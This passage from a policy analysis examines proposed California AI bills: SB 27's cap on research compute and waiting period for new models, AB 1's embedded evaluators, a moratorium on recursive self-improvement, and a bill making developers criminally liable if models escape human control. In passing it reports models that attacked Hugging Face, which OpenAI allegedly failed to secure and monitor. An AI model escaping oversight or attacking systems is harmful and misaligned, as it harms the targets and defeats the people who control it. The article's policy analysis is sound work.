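A cap of this kind would have a strong effect at first and a weaker one later. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its computing power for research and the cap is 30%. Its research computing falls by half at once. But if its total computing power doubles every year, it will be back at the old level a year later and will then grow as quickly as before. More generally,

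delay = doubling time × log₂(old share ÷ capped share)

so a cap of 45% would cost this developer only about five months. Research also depends on good ideas, and half the computing power does not mean half the progress. To slow growth for longer, the state would have to keep lowering the percentage. Focal News reports that OES would adjust the caps quarterly.

A percentage cap also treats companies unequally. A developer with many customers can do more research because its total computing capacity is larger, and it can raise its research allowance by building more capacity for customers. A research company with few customers would have to leave most of its computers idle or rent them out.

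**A waiting period for new models.** The bill would bar a developer from using a model to automate frontier AI research for some time after the developer last changed the model's weights. The length of this wait is left blank too. During the wait, the developer could still train and evaluate the model, use it for safety and security work, and sell access to it.

The wait matters more as research becomes more automated. If each new generation of models takes w months to build with the help of the previous one, and the wait is L months, then

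generations per year = 12 ÷ (w + L)

With a three-month wait, a developer that needs nine months per model generation would produce one generation a year instead of 1.33. A developer that had automated its research and needed only one month would produce three a year instead of twelve. The formula exaggerates the effect, since people and older models can keep working during the wait. But it shows why Lifland and colleagues think the cap would slow development immediately, while the wait would have a larger effect if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly.

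**Further state powers.** From July 2027, OES could limit the rate of progress in other ways or require developers to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* notes that the state would first have to make regulatory findings and review less burdensome options. Developers would also publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and use of computing power, along with surveys of how much AI speeds up their employees' work.

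This combination resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, which depends on a regulator that can measure what it is limiting. Such measurement would be difficult under SB 27.

### Can the state measure and enforce a speed limit?

The cap counts computing operations, and developers could choose how to count them. One method may rate one type of chip as twice as powerful as another even though both do the same amount of useful research. If a company had equal numbers of both and used all the lower-rated chips, and only those, for research, it would report a research share of one-third, although research took half of its real capacity. Lifland and colleagues point out that companies with a wide mix of chips would have the most room to understate their research share. The state could fix this by prescribing one method, but it would have to update the method as chips changed.

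The exemption for models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer is a bigger weakness, because developers can use these models for research without waiting. Lifland and colleagues believe training methods are improving so quickly that a new model below the threshold could already outperform the older, larger models available after a wait of several months. A developer would then lose little by switching to smaller models. Spending on smaller models might also not count toward the $1 billion test, which would exempt some companies from the cap altogether. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption, which would close the loophole but extend the rule to a great deal of ordinary software.

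Developers might also get research from others. A start-up could use a large developer's newest model without waiting, and the developer could then obtain the start-up's discoveries. A rule against this would be hard to write because companies buy research from one another all the time.

Nobody would independently verify the monthly reports until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap was due to start, and the regulator would have no power to audit developers in the meantime. If AB 1 also passed, its embedded evaluators might be able to check the figures sooner. Otherwise, the state would have to rely on developers' own measurements to enforce the cap.

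The daily fine for each violation could reach $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves this percentage blank as well. At $1 million a day, a violation that lasted a year would cost $365 million. That might deter a company that had just passed the $1 billion spending test, but it is about 0.3% of what OpenAI raised in March 2026.

SB 27's first limits would also start quickly, on 1 April 2027, nine months before an ordinary bill passed that year would take effect. To meet that date, lawmakers would probably need an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote, and SB 1047 did not get two-thirds in the Assembly. One member of Lifland's group thinks there is an even chance that AI systems will outperform human AI researchers by May 2027, and the others see an even chance by later that year. By these forecasts, a law that took effect in 2028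 would more likely than not come too late.

They estimate, "quite optimistically", that the bill might gain a year or so. A year would be valuable if researchers used it to make models safer or governments used it to agree on wider rules. If neither happened, California would delay the benefits of better AI and face the same danger afterward.

### A moratorium and criminal penalties

McNerney introduced two bills of his own. According to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), one would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement, and the other would require outside evaluators to provide continuous human oversight of AI development. These appear to be SB 11 and SB 13, respectively. Mowshowitz calls SB 11 an outright moratorium and believes SB 13 would build on AB 1. Focal News says the second bill relies on evaluators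 from an earlier law, which is more likely to be McNerney's SB 813 than AB 1. KTVU reports that the package would also create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans.

If both AB 1 and SB 13 advance, lawmakers will have to decide whether the state assigns evaluators or approves private organizations to do the evaluations. The choice affects the evaluators' independence, since a developer that can pick its own organization may look for a lenient one.

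A moratorium avoids arguments over percentages but depends heavily on how recursive self-improvement is defined. The governor's office describes it as a model designing its own successor "without human input". Under that definition, a company could avoid the pause by having one employee approve each step. A definition that covered any use of AI in AI research would ban what the leading developers already do every day. SB 27's limits are easier to evade in some ways, but they restrict an amount rather than a single event, which fits the way research is automated by degrees.

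Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that lawmakers introduced more than a dozen AI bills that day, including one that would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control. The threat of prison might make executives more careful to prevent an escape, but it might also make them slower to report one, which would work against AB 1.

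### Would developers leave, or would rivals catch up?

SB 27 would give developers a stronger reason to leave California than SB 1047 would have, because it limits research itself. SB 53 is a much lighter law, so the state's experience since then doesn't help much in predicting whether developers would leave.

How much a company could gain by leaving California depends on which of its activities make it subject to the law. A rule for everyone who sells models in California would still apply to a developer in Texas. But SB 27 also governs what a company does internally before it sells anything. A developer with all its researchers and data centers in Texas could argue that California has no authority over that work, and it would have a stronger case than a challenger to SB 53 would.

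Foreign rivals are a harder problem, because California cannot regulate a laboratory in China that sells nothing in the state. If adversaries can match the leading models within months, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, American developers could lose their lead during a one-year slowdown. Lifland and colleagues hope instead that the extra time would help bring about federal and international limits. The case for SB 27 therefore depends partly on other governments following California. New York and Illinois did so on disclosure, but those requirements placed little burden on their companies.

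This objection applies less to AB 1. An embedded evaluator might occasionally delay a project but would not impose a slower pace on everyone, and a company considering leaving would have to weigh that inconvenience against losing access to the Bay Area's researchers and investors.

### Who supports the bills

Reports differ on Attorney General Rob Bonta's role in the bills. In California, only a legislator can introduce a bill, and its sponsors are the outside groups or officials who propose it and campaign for it. CBS News loosely described Bonta as introducing SB 27 with Becker, but according to Data Governance Signal he is one of its sponsors, along with Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan names only those two groups as sponsors of AB 1, while Mowshowitz writes that Bonta formally co-sponsored both bills. White reports that Bonta supported a slate of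 bills, including one that would add to SB 53. Bonta's support for AB 1 therefore seems clear, but his formal sponsorship is uncertain.

Bonta has also tried to use existing law. In November the attorney general's office sued OpenAI, accusing it of failing to secure and monitor the models that attacked Hugging Face and of failing to promptly disclose the attack and related incidents. Bonta said that new technology does not put its makers above the law. If the suit succeeds, it will support the skeptics' claim that existing law can reach AI companies. But a lawsuit filed four months after an attack can only punish the company or change its later conduct. Bonta presented SB 27 as a way to address the causes.

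Developers accept much more regulation than they did in 2024, though not necessarily as much as these bills would impose. Lifland and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had thought SB 1047 premature, has written about a waiting period like the one in SB 27. But in an October letter to Newsom, which Leathley reported, Anthropic proposed that courts decide whether to block a dangerous AI program, while AB 1 would leave that decision to an emergency office. A judge would act more slowly but could better protect a company from an official's mistake.

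Some employees went further. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supported both bills, based on early descriptions, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hoped Google would support them. An OpenAI employee known as Roon thought AB 1 seemed good but had mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its cap on the share of computing power. None of them spoke for their employer, and executives of leading AI companies had endorsed self-regulation only months earlier, so the employees' views are a poor guide to how the companies will lobby.

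So far, the most specific criticism of the bills concerns the remedy they propose. Roon objected to one way of measuring, and Lifland and colleagues fear that SB 27 will do too little. Mowshowitz expects others to complain that rules for frontier developers protect those companies from competition. He answers that the bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. He is right about the direct costs, since smaller rivals would escape SB 27's limits.

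But these reactions came within two days of the bills' introduction, mostly from the bills' supporters. The praise for the November report came largely through the governor's office, which had a strong incentive to select favorable comments. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng still deny that AI threatens human survival, and witnesses may repeat their arguments once committees hold hearings. The trade associations that opposed SB 53 objected mainly to its scope, deadlines and fines. AB 1 would tighten the deadlines and SB 27 would raise the fines, so those groups can oppose both bills without disputing the danger.

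Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said in November that "the companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety" and promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America. He was referring to the administration's recommendations, which include a power to cap recursive self-improvement but do not specify a percentage or waiting period. At the press conference for SB 27, Adler urged Becerra to make the bill a priority.
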